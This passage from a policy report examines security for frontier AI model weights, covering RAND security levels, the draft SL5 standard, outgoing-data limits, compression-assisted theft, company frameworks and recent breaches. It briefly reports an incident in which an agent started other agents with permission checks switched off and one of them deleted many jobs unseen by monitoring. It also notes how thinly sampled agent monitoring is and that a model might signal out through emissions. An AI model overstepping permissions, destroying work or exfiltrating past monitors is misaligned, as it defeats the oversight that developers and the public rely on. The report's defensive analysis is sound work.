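*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how seven American security regimes, in fields from nuclear power to health records, handle this choice. Prescribed controls are clearer and easier to enforce, but a company can complete the list and assume that it is secure, which one expert called a "check-the-box" exercise. The payment card industry, for example, certifies businesses partly on automatic scans. When researchers tested the scanners, some repeatedly missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses had received certificates.

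A holder of AI models could fail in the same way. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A company might meet every SL3 requirement on its main system but forget an old copy of the weights on a test server. A thief could then steal the weights from that server, even if an auditor had found almost everything in order.

Goals leave more room for differences between holders. The American rules for chemical plants set 18 security objectives and let each plant choose how to meet them. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A fence around the open campus would make little sense, but good control of the building's doors could serve the same purpose. Similarly, an evaluator with one isolated machine and a cloud host with thousands of servers need different defences for the same model.

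Anthropic's goal for the security standard it calls ASL-3 is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic for giving no quantitative threshold that its measures should meet. Without one, two honest auditors could disagree about what "highly protected" means, and so about whether a holder has met the goal.

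A numerical threshold would make the requirement precise, but proving that a company had met it would be very expensive. Suppose an OC3 operation must have less than a 1% chance of success. To show this with 95% confidence from tests alone, testers would need 299 independent attempts without a success, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. An OC3 operation has a budget of up to $1 million, so realistic tests could cost about $300 million. A 10% threshold would require 29 failed attempts, costing up to $29 million. Even then, the results would apply only to the system as tested, and the company would probably have changed it several times before the tests finished.

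Penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a system with its owner's permission, are much better at exposing false claims of security than at confirming true ones, because a single successful break-in shows that something is wrong, and usually what. This is a good reason to combine them with prescribed controls. The controls make every holder deal with attacks that people already understand, while the testers look for overlooked weaknesses, such as a forgotten server. Mitch and colleagues propose such a mixture for their strictest model of AI regulation, with some fixed controls, some goals, requirements that vary with risk, and independent penetration tests by the government.

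Judging by where RAND's experts agreed, a standard could prescribe nearly all of SL1 and SL2, along with the parts of SL3 that are easy to check, such as central storage and approval by two people. For output limits, the number of people with access and most of SL4, where the experts disagreed and the technology is still changing, it would be safer to set goals and test whether the holder meets them.

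It is uncertain how much better this would work than a plain list. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which kind of regime produces the best security, because so little public data exists on how well the regulated companies perform. Regular government tests of AI developers would at least produce some, if the testers recorded their failures as carefully as their successes.

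## What would stop the most capable states?

RAND's highest security level, SL5, has to withstand an OC5 operation, in which a state puts up to a thousand people and $1 billion into one target over several years. According to Faisal, OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, has worked since March 2025 on how to close that gap. Its contributors include security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and former officials. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project wants American developers to be able to adopt SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask companies to adopt it now. The Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the project's senior director, describes its purpose as keeping unsafe models from spreading to hostile states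 and groups, and allowing more time for research on controlling such models.

### The draft standard

In March 2026 the Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard, a non-binding draft written by Thiergart and colleagues. They thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, but note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the contents.

The draft's main scenario is a developer that has nearly automated AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal the model or sabotage it. The draft therefore covers more than the model's weights, including research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into the model (which an attacker could poison) and the model's answers (which an attacker could use for distillation).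 Each company decides which of its models are dangerous enough to count as "covered models", so a company that sets its threshold high enough would not have to protect anything at SL5.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. It reprints NIST's text for each control, fills in some of the blanks that NIST leaves to the user, and adds guidance. For example, NIST's control on exfiltration requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test its defences at intervals it chooses. Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware limit on outgoing data, but do not specify the size of the limit or how often to test.

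The draft has 43 controls in ten of NIST's families. Eleven cover systems and communications, and nine cover the supply chain. For ten of the 43, the added guidance mostly refers the reader to another NIST publication on suppliers. Requirements for buildings have a separate chapter because NIST's catalogue has no direct equivalent for them.

A company that met all 43 measures would still not be at SL5, because they are only the ones that take years to prepare. The full standard will add them to Impact Level 6 (IL6), which *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information.

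The work falls into five streams, each with problems that Thiergart and colleagues list as unsolved:

| Stream | Main requirements | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; a hardware limit on data leaving the systems with the weights | How low to set the limit; whether long-distance links can be safe |
| Physical | Sealed, shielded rooms with double-door entry | Whether a company can credibly certify its own rooms |
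| Machine | Chips that shut out the computer they are plugged into and resist tampering | Whether such chips will be available in time |
| Personnel | Five levels of vetting; two people present in sensitive areas | Whether private vetting can be good enough |
| Supply chain | Inspection of hardware; screening of all incoming data | Whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data |

### Working inside an air gap

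The researcher who wanted to know which parts of her company's model respond to questions about viruses could still do her experiment at SL5. She would leave her phone outside and pass through two interlocking doors into what the draft calls a Red Zone, where a second authorised person has to be present. Her terminal would be on the SL5 network, which has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary systems. She could write and test code there fairly freely, and so could AI agents, provided their experiments ran on confined machines with few privileges.

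The weights are kept off that part of the network, in a weight enclave, which is a smaller isolated network inside a single building with as little software as possible. To look inside the model, she has to send her program into the enclave, where nobody may write code interactively. The company tests and signs the program first, and the chips run only signed code. Hardware limits the speed of the link that carries her results out, so it helps if the program summarises them before sending.

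The wider SL5 network can span several cities. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. But enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to each other, and any transfer too large for the limited link has to travel on encrypted drives.

This would make it hard to train one model across several sites. Copies of a model that train together normally exchange corrections after every step. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that a model with 671 billion weights would exchange about 1.3 terabytes per step, with a step about every ten seconds, which no courier could keep up with. They also tested a method in which the copies synchronise only once every 500 steps. For a small model, it cut the traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about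 100 gigabytes. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange of drives a day, but they don't know whether this is practical for frontier models.

### Rooms, chips, people and data

The Red Zones follow the American rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and all equipment is wired. Metal shielding stops radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. Inside an enclave, the racks that process covered models need their own shielding, which cuts escaping signals by 100 decibels, or to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues intend this shielding to guard against spies, but they also mention that an advanced model might learn to vary a machine's emissions to send messages out.

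Commercial AI chips lack protection against physical attack. They also let an intruder combine permitted operations that are harmless on their own into a sequence that leaks the weights. The chip could guard against this by checking that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, the company could allow only large, fixed blocks of operations that it has verified in advance. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

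Employees at every level fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and those at the top two levels are also interviewed. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But it can use only sources lawfully open to a private employer, and state laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that these measures are enough against a major intelligence service.

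The personnel rules also seem to conflict with the network rules. Only people with the highest clearance, which the draft describes as a role for custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone unescorted. But every terminal on the SL5 network must be in a Red Zone. If ordinary research happens on that network, as planned in the draft, hundreds of researchers would need either a custodian's clearance or a custodian to escort them. Suppose 500 researchers lack the clearance and one escort can watch five of them. The company would need 100 escorts per shift, each with more access than the people they are watching.

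Incoming data waits in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the software flags. This is the weakest part of the design by the drafters' account, since they write that the best available methods don't work against sophisticated attackers. A developer can't stop taking in data, because training depends on it.

### What a public service leaves exposed

The public can't reach any part of the SL5 network, so a developer can't sell access to a model from inside it. To serve customers, the developer has to run at least one copy on machines with a path to the internet, and often several copies run in other companies' clouds. A thief would target one of those copies, because they contain the same weights as the copy in the SL5 network and would be easier to steal.

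Customers of a public service can also collect the model's answers for distillation, and anyone with a stolen password can use the model. SL5 cannot prevent either once the service is open.

In practice, SL5 protects models that a developer keeps for internal use, and it protects models for sale only until their release. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect the most valuable models to work mainly on research. A developer could keep its strongest model in an enclave and sell a weaker one under lighter protection. A regulator who required SL5 for a particular model would in effect be banning its public sale, and would have to justify that ban.

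### How slowly should data leave?

The limit on outgoing data depends less on detecting intruders than any other part of the design does, because even an undetected thief can't send data faster than the hardware allows. The limit works because weights are far larger than most useful results.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time to copy it is the size divided by the speed of the link:

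At 1 gigabit per second: 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

At 1 megabit per second: 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

Defenders would therefore have an afternoon to react if the thief used an ordinary fast connection, or half a year if the link were limited to 1 megabit per second. But developers often compress models to a quarter of their full size, with little loss of quality, to make them cheaper to run. A thief who compressed the model this way before sending it would need only 46 days on the slower link.

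One megabit per second carries about 21,000 words a second at six bytes a word, which is plenty for a research team reading summaries but very little for a public service. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips answering questions at full speed sends out about 1.4 megabytes (11 megabits) per second. A link with that capacity could carry the whole uncompressed model in a little over 16 days, and a large service runs many such groups. A thief would have to hide the weights among real answers and so couldn't use all the capacity. Even so, limiting outgoing data gives strong protection to an internal model but much less to one that serves millions of customers.

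Sarbakysh and Moskvin studied limits on outgoing data for another purpose, to check that a data centre isn't training new models. They note that Anthropic's ASL-3 security already includes such limits.

### Compression helps the thief

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief can compress a model's weights much more than a developer would, because the thief doesn't need the compressed model to run well immediately. The thief can repair the damage after the theft with some further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. The researchers conclude that thieves could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100, which would cut the time for a theft from months to days.

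The lower figure has better support than the higher one. Sixteenfold compression followed by repair training lowered a small model's score on a general knowledge test only from 56.5% to 54.9%. That model had 1.5 billion weights. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly tenfold compression, though it got only a twentieth as much repair training. The case for 100 times or more rests on larger models whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but Brown and colleagues didn't test how well those models worked after compression. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, so a holder would be rash to assume that compression would badly degrade one.

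Speed matters partly because a slow thief is more likely to get caught. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day, which they set at 0.1%. The table applies that figure, and a more hopeful 1%, to the 2-terabyte model and the 1-megabit link:

| Compression | Time to copy | Chance of finishing undetected at 0.1% a day | At 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 185 days | 83% | 16% |
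| 4 times | 46 days | 95% | 63% |
| 16 times | 12 days | 99% | 89% |
| 100 times | 2 days | Over 99% | 98% |

The limit on outgoing data does little without good monitoring. If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, a thief who needs six months would still finish undetected five times out of six. Good monitoring improves those odds only if the theft takes months, and heavy compression of the model's weights makes it much shorter.

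The obvious answer is to lower the limit on outgoing data. If the enclave could send out no more than about 5 kilobits per second, or roughly 105 words a second across all its users, a copy of the weights compressed to a hundredth of its size would take a full year to get out. Under the limit RAND suggests for SL4, 5% of the size of the weights per year, the same copy would take about ten weeks. Thiergart and colleagues let each company set its own limit according to the size of the model and the threat. That may be sensible while the research is unsettled, but it gives auditors no figure they can use to fail a company whose limit is too high.

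Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that change the weights themselves:

- They trained a model so that its weights were harder to compress. This raised the thief's costs by a modest 3–10%.
- They kept rearranging the stored weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. They then found a way for a thief to get around this, at least for individual parts of the model.
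- They hid a mark in the weights that records where and when that copy was stored. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary further training.

They prefer the third, a mark in the weights, which is cheap and could show a company which site had leaked. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The mark doesn't prevent theft, and the owner can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights, so it is useful against someone who publishes a model but much less useful against an intelligence service that keeps its copy secret.

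Limits on data transfer inside the data centre may do more. A service that produces images, speech or video needs a much faster outgoing link than one that produces text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines that send only text to the machines that generate the other media, so that the language model's weights are never on a machine with a fast outgoing link.

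### Why construction has to start now

The Task Force's target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, which is one to three years from December 2026. Three of the things a company needs for SL5 can't be added at the end.

Builders have to design some defences into a data centre from the start, including shielding, a filtered power supply and unbroken walls. The choice of site also determines how many fences and guarded areas can surround the sensitive rooms. A company that puts up an ordinary data centre in 2027 may have to build another one later to get these protections.

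Chips take longer because engineers have to build security features into the design before manufacturing, and Thiergart and colleagues say such features take years to develop. A buyer who asks for them after the chip exists must wait for a later generation. If development took three years from today, the chips would arrive at the end of the Task Force's window.

Vetting takes time because investigators check each person individually. If a company needed 600 people with the highest clearance and its investigators could finish 25 a month, the work would take two years. Changes in the law, which Thiergart and colleagues think may be necessary, could take even longer.

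A company can therefore switch on SL5 within months, as promised, only if it has already done most of the work. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks it likely that, on the present path, automated AI research will arrive before SL5 does. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, so even a company that met the Task Force's schedule might have the model attackers most want to steal before it had a building secure enough to hold it.

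### What it costs, and who would pay

Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. These sites could be used to test the technology and, in an emergency, to house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

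That estimate covers entire data centres, which developers are building anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of it is due to SL5. For a site that would otherwise cost $30 billion, SL5 would cost $3 billion if it added a tenth to the price and $30 billion if it doubled it. Nevo gives no breakdown that would help to show which is closer.

Slower research may hurt developers more than the expense of construction. Neither Nevo nor Thiergart and colleagues estimate how much signed code, escorts, low-bandwidth links and a smaller hiring pool would slow research, but an example shows how the delay could affect a company's incentives. Suppose the precautions cut a developer's output by 20%, so that a year's research took 15 months, and that a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. A company that cared only about its lead would be giving up three months for certain to avoid a possible loss of six.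 That is worthwhile only if SL5 lowers the chance of theft by more than 50 percentage points, and few companies will believe that it does.

If a dangerous model spreads, the company that built it may lose its lead, but other people bear most of the harm. Nevo argues for government action on these grounds, and adds that a company that invests heavily in security while its competitors don't will fall behind them. *AI Security Priorities* likewise calls for public investment in protections that no company could justify commercially. Several of its authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from such spending, but the economic argument doesn't depend on them. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further, arguing that Washington should treat the security of these companies as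 its own responsibility.

Besides supplying money, a government can investigate people in ways that a private employer can't, and it can warn companies about particular spies. The US government also has methods of resisting tampering that it has been reluctant to share, and encryption devices that only agencies and their contractors may buy. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter as a foreign intelligence service would, with zero-days, break-ins and the logins of real employees.

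Such help would change who controls the model. Nevo's full-scale sites would belong to the government, and private partners would help run them, much as contractors run the American nuclear laboratories. A developer that moved its best model into one would be better protected from foreign states but would depend more on its own government.

### Is any system proof against a determined state?

Many people with experience of high-security work would say that even an enclave could not stop the most capable states, and some of RAND's experts doubted that anything could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. One reason for doubt is that an enclave is in daily use, so people, programs and spare parts have to keep going in. Someone who altered a chip at the factory could also bypass the other protections. The limit on outgoing data applies only to the network, so it would not stop someone from carrying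 out a 2-terabyte drive in a pocket.

Sceptics also doubt that companies would follow the draft. The isolation and supplier rules are so disruptive that a company in a race would probably adopt something weaker and call it SL5. A company that did follow them faithfully might lose the race to one that didn't, and the most dangerous model would then be less well defended. On this view, effort would be better spent preparing for the aftermath of a theft.

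The usual reply is that imperfect security is still worth having. A defence can succeed by making a theft slow, expensive or likely to be noticed. Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" the top operations of the most capable states.

Of these, the most convincing reason is that OC5 operations are rare even for the most capable states. If SL5 reliably stopped everything weaker, a state would have to use one of them on a single model and give up some other target. That would reduce the number of thefts even if every OC5 operation succeeded. A government can further discourage theft by threatening to retaliate, and *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy for deterring such theft as the most important item on its list. But threats work only if the victim can discover the theft and identify the thief.

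The value of delay depends on how quickly models become outdated. If freely downloadable models stay only months behind the best closed ones, a spy who needs two years to steal a model will end up with abilities that anyone can download. But a spy with lasting access can wait and steal the next model instead. And if AI starts to automate AI research, a lead of a few weeks could matter more than a six-month lead does now.

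Detection is the least dependable of the three, since advanced groups often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. An enclave should be easier to watch than an ordinary company network because so little is supposed to happen in it, but nobody has shown how much easier. The quarterly attacks Nevo proposes could begin to measure this on a pilot site, long before a full-scale one is ready.

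## How well protected are the leading developers today?

Leading developers make their security promises in frontier safety frameworks, which set out the protections a company will add if a model has certain dangerous abilities. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic's promises in the table come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The others come from the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework, and from a pledge that the Chinese company Z.ai signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Some of these promises may no longer be in force, because developers revise such documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

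| Developer | What triggers protection | Promised security | Attackers covered or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard | Leaves out sophisticated insiders and states using new attack methods |
| OpenAI (2025) | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI | A list of controls, such as layered defences and limited access | Names no class of attacker |
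| Google DeepMind (2025) | Help with weapons or hacking; much faster AI research; fully automated AI research | About SL2; SL3; SL4 | Follows RAND's classes |
| Meta (2025) | "High" or "critical" risk from weapons or hacking | Access for a limited team; protection against hacking and exfiltration | Names no class of attacker |
| xAI (2025) | None | Enough to stop theft by a motivated non-state attacker | Leaves out states |
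| Z.ai (2024) | None | Investment in cybersecurity and insider protection for unreleased weights | Names insiders only |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three other leading Chinese developers, have published the weights of many of their strongest models. At these companies, security against theft matters only for models they withhold or have not yet released.

Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to judge because it uses RAND's security levels. The company promises SL2 for a model that could help terrorists build a weapon. SL2 is meant to stop a professional hacker working alone, but RAND puts well-resourced terrorists in the next class of attacker up, so some terrorists could be expected to beat it.

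For more dangerous models, Anthropic's own plans differ from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. In that case, it plans to run experimental security projects, monitor its internal work much more fully, and publish reports on the risk.

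Even the recommended level may be too low. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing a model that automates AI research would not make any group, including one backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such a model would obviously be a top priority for a rival state, and RAND's security level for defending against states' top-priority operations is SL5.

### How the promises have weakened

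Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without security and other measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one company stopped to improve its protections while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

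According to an unofficial copy of the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's second reason was that it might be impossible for one company to meet the higher levels. It cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies. The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post with the same title, saying that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

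Although a company shouldn't promise something it can't do, Anthropic's new policy constrains it less than the old one did. Inadequate security was supposed to stop training or release, but now Anthropic mainly has to describe the risk and explain why it went ahead. Two commitments to delay remain, both for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. Neither commitment covers a close race against a competitor with weak protections, when a company would be most tempted to neglect its own.

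Anthropic's argument is strongest when several companies hold equally dangerous models, because extra security at some of them achieves little if another protects its model badly. The argument is weak when only one company has a dangerous ability, since that company's security is then the only thing keeping the ability from spreading. The commitment for a company in the lead is meant for this situation, but it wouldn't cover a model that was uniquely good at designing biological weapons and couldn't yet automate AI research.

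OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their 2025 promises partly conditional on what others did. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If each company waits for the others, all three could follow their policies and still leave their models poorly protected.

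An earlier change narrowed the list of attackers the standard is meant to stop. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone working for a state from inside the company. Previously it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the danger from weapons came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal a model.

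This reasoning is incomplete because a thief could publish the weights. A single employee who did so would give everyone a model without safeguards, and nobody could withdraw it.

The standard still covers spying by other companies. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that those companies include Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three sell access to Claude through their own clouds, and makers of commercial AI chips don't claim that their chips can resist someone with physical access to the machine. Contracts and the threat of a lawsuit probably protect Anthropic from these three companies better than any technical control.

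### What Anthropic discloses about itself

The people who run a company's systems know the most about how secure those systems are, but they have reasons to present that security well. Outsiders who break in see one weakness firsthand. Reviewers without access have to guess at much of what they judge, and those who grade published policies don't see any systems.

The best inside account is the risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the 186-page document, Anthropic says that ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic also says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

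This is strong evidence about Anthropic, since a company gains little by exaggerating its own weakness, but much weaker evidence about the other developers, whose systems Anthropic has no obvious way to inspect.

Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights, hardware security keys, a list of permitted programs, and a new login every hour for powerful cloud accounts. Several match RAND's requirements for SL3. But a limit on outgoing data could be strict or nearly useless depending on where it is set, and Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six.

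Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a report's redacted parts only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust didn't request one for the August report, which covers an unreleased model, used only inside the company, that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

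One incident in the August report shows how much an insider might do unseen, though it didn't involve weights. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out from the missing jobs, not from its monitoring. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked those agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such machines.

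Coverage is also thin where monitoring exists. For one large class of internal traffic, the main monitor samples 0.2% of the records. If a misbehaving agent left 50 records there and the monitor sampled at random, the chance of its seeing even one would be:

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 10%

Early in 2026, a staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them. This was a real test by an outsider with access, but it did not cover the defences around the model weights.

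### Is Anthropic improving fast enough?

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the model that most needs protection could arrive several months before these improvements are in place. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

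Work on stronger isolation has been slower. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company planned to finish the first phase of an experiment with isolated networks by 15 May 2026, then moved the date to 30 September to put more effort into general hardening. In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but had not focused on physical security, which was also part of the plan, because of other priorities.

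The delay was defensible because attackers look for the weakest point, so fixing many ordinary faults may do more good this year than perfecting one isolated environment. But in May Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it was more optimistic and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It hasn't said which models, or how strict the isolation will be.

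### Outsiders who got in

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Three people are closer to RAND's lone professional (OC2) than to its team of ten (OC3), although AI may have made them more productive. The incident shows that a weak attacker could get past at least some of OpenAI's defences, but it doesn't show that Hacktron could have stolen a model, because breaking into a company is only one step towards its weights.

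Anthropic had a similar failure in April, the month it withheld Claude Mythos as too risky to release. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a supplier's data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including a preview version of Mythos. The key let them use the preview for about two weeks without having to steal its weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out and says that nobody reached the weights.

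Both cases are reliable evidence of specific security weaknesses, which the companies have strong reason to fix. The cases don't show how many other weaknesses remain, or whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would have done better against the same people.

### The December 2026 reviews

The best-known judgement of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security comes from reviews that the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026. They put both companies at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

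One named expert supports the rating. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their models, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen may have drawn on much of the same information as the reviewers, so this may not be an independent finding.

Anthropic's objection is serious. Many SL3 requirements concern things an outsider can't easily see, such as how many people can copy the weights or whether a second person checks each request. Reviewers would underrate a company that keeps its good controls secret and overrate one whose published controls often fail. They could reasonably place a company somewhere around SL3, but "at or just below" suggests more precision than they could have had.

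Anthropic could fully meet the security standard in its own policy and still fall short of RAND's SL3, because SL3 requires withstanding an insider with legitimate access, and Anthropic's standard covers ordinary insiders but not sophisticated ones. Anthropic and the reviewers agree that the company could not keep out a capable state.

The case is weaker for OpenAI because it rests mainly on the unnamed sources, Rosen and the Hacktron break-in. The reviews in the newspaper's account didn't cover Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. Anthropic looks bad partly because it has disclosed so much, and companies that disclose less aren't necessarily safer.

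### Grades for published policies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

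The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. For the winter 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 safety indicators, and none got better than a C+.

Both exercises graded written frameworks and did not test any defences. A company that protects its weights well could score badly because its framework is vague, and a company could score well on a framework it ignores. Security was also only a small part of what the graders looked at. Low scores are therefore poor evidence of how hard a model would be to steal. They do show that companies have made few commitments that an outsider could hold them to, which matters if a regulator wants to rely on those commitments.

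### Do companies have enough reason to spend more?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to. She sees a mismatch between what they say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security.

Such a mismatch could arise when most of the harm from a theft falls on others. Suppose, using invented figures, that an upgrade costs a developer $400 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. A theft would cost the developer $4 billion and everyone else $40 billion.

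Expected saving for the developer: 0.05 × $4 billion = $200 million

Expected saving for everyone: 0.05 × $44 billion = $2.2 billion

The developer would reject an upgrade even if its value to society were more than five times its price. Each of the security measures Rosen recommends could also slow research. They are to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can reach, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. A company that adopts them when its competitors don't may fall behind.

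On the other hand, weights are among a developer's most valuable assets. If a theft would cost the developer in the example more than $8 billion, buying the upgrade would be in its own interest. A loss of that size isn't absurd for a company like Anthropic, which spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing power and infrastructure. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to the threat by recruiting from American intelligence agencies, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA.

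Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, because anyone who wants a model without safeguards will have fewer other ways to get one. It also expects its models to become harder to protect as they spread to new data centres, some run by providers with less mature security.

How much a theft would cost the developer depends on who the thief is. The developer keeps its own copy of the weights, so it loses money mainly if the thief competes with it or if customers lose confidence. A rival company that built a product on stolen weights could do enormous commercial damage, while an intelligence service that used them in secret might cost the developer almost nothing. A terrorist group would not take away customers, though the developer could face lawsuits and public anger after an attack. A company that considered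 only its profits would therefore guard most carefully against commercial rivals and spend too little on stopping the spies and terrorists that a nonproliferation policy is meant to keep out.

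## What security does the law already require?

Lawmakers who want developers to spend more on security than profit alone would justify can require them to meet a security standard, publish their security practices, or report break-ins. Only a required standard obliges a company to protect its model better. Publication and reporting help indirectly, by showing outsiders which companies are careless.

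Older laws require even less. The theft and espionage statutes punish people such as Linwei Ding, not the employer that failed to notice the theft. American trade-secret law gives developers a mild incentive to secure their models, because an owner who took no reasonable measures to keep something secret can't claim protection for it. But measures can be reasonable for a business and still be far too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service.

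### The European Union sets a standard

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the duty applies to models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and to smaller ones that the European AI Office designates.

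The Act doesn't define "adequate". The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can show compliance in other ways. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act still applies to its models. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, says the Code's security measures aim to prevent theft and unauthorised release or access throughout a model's life.

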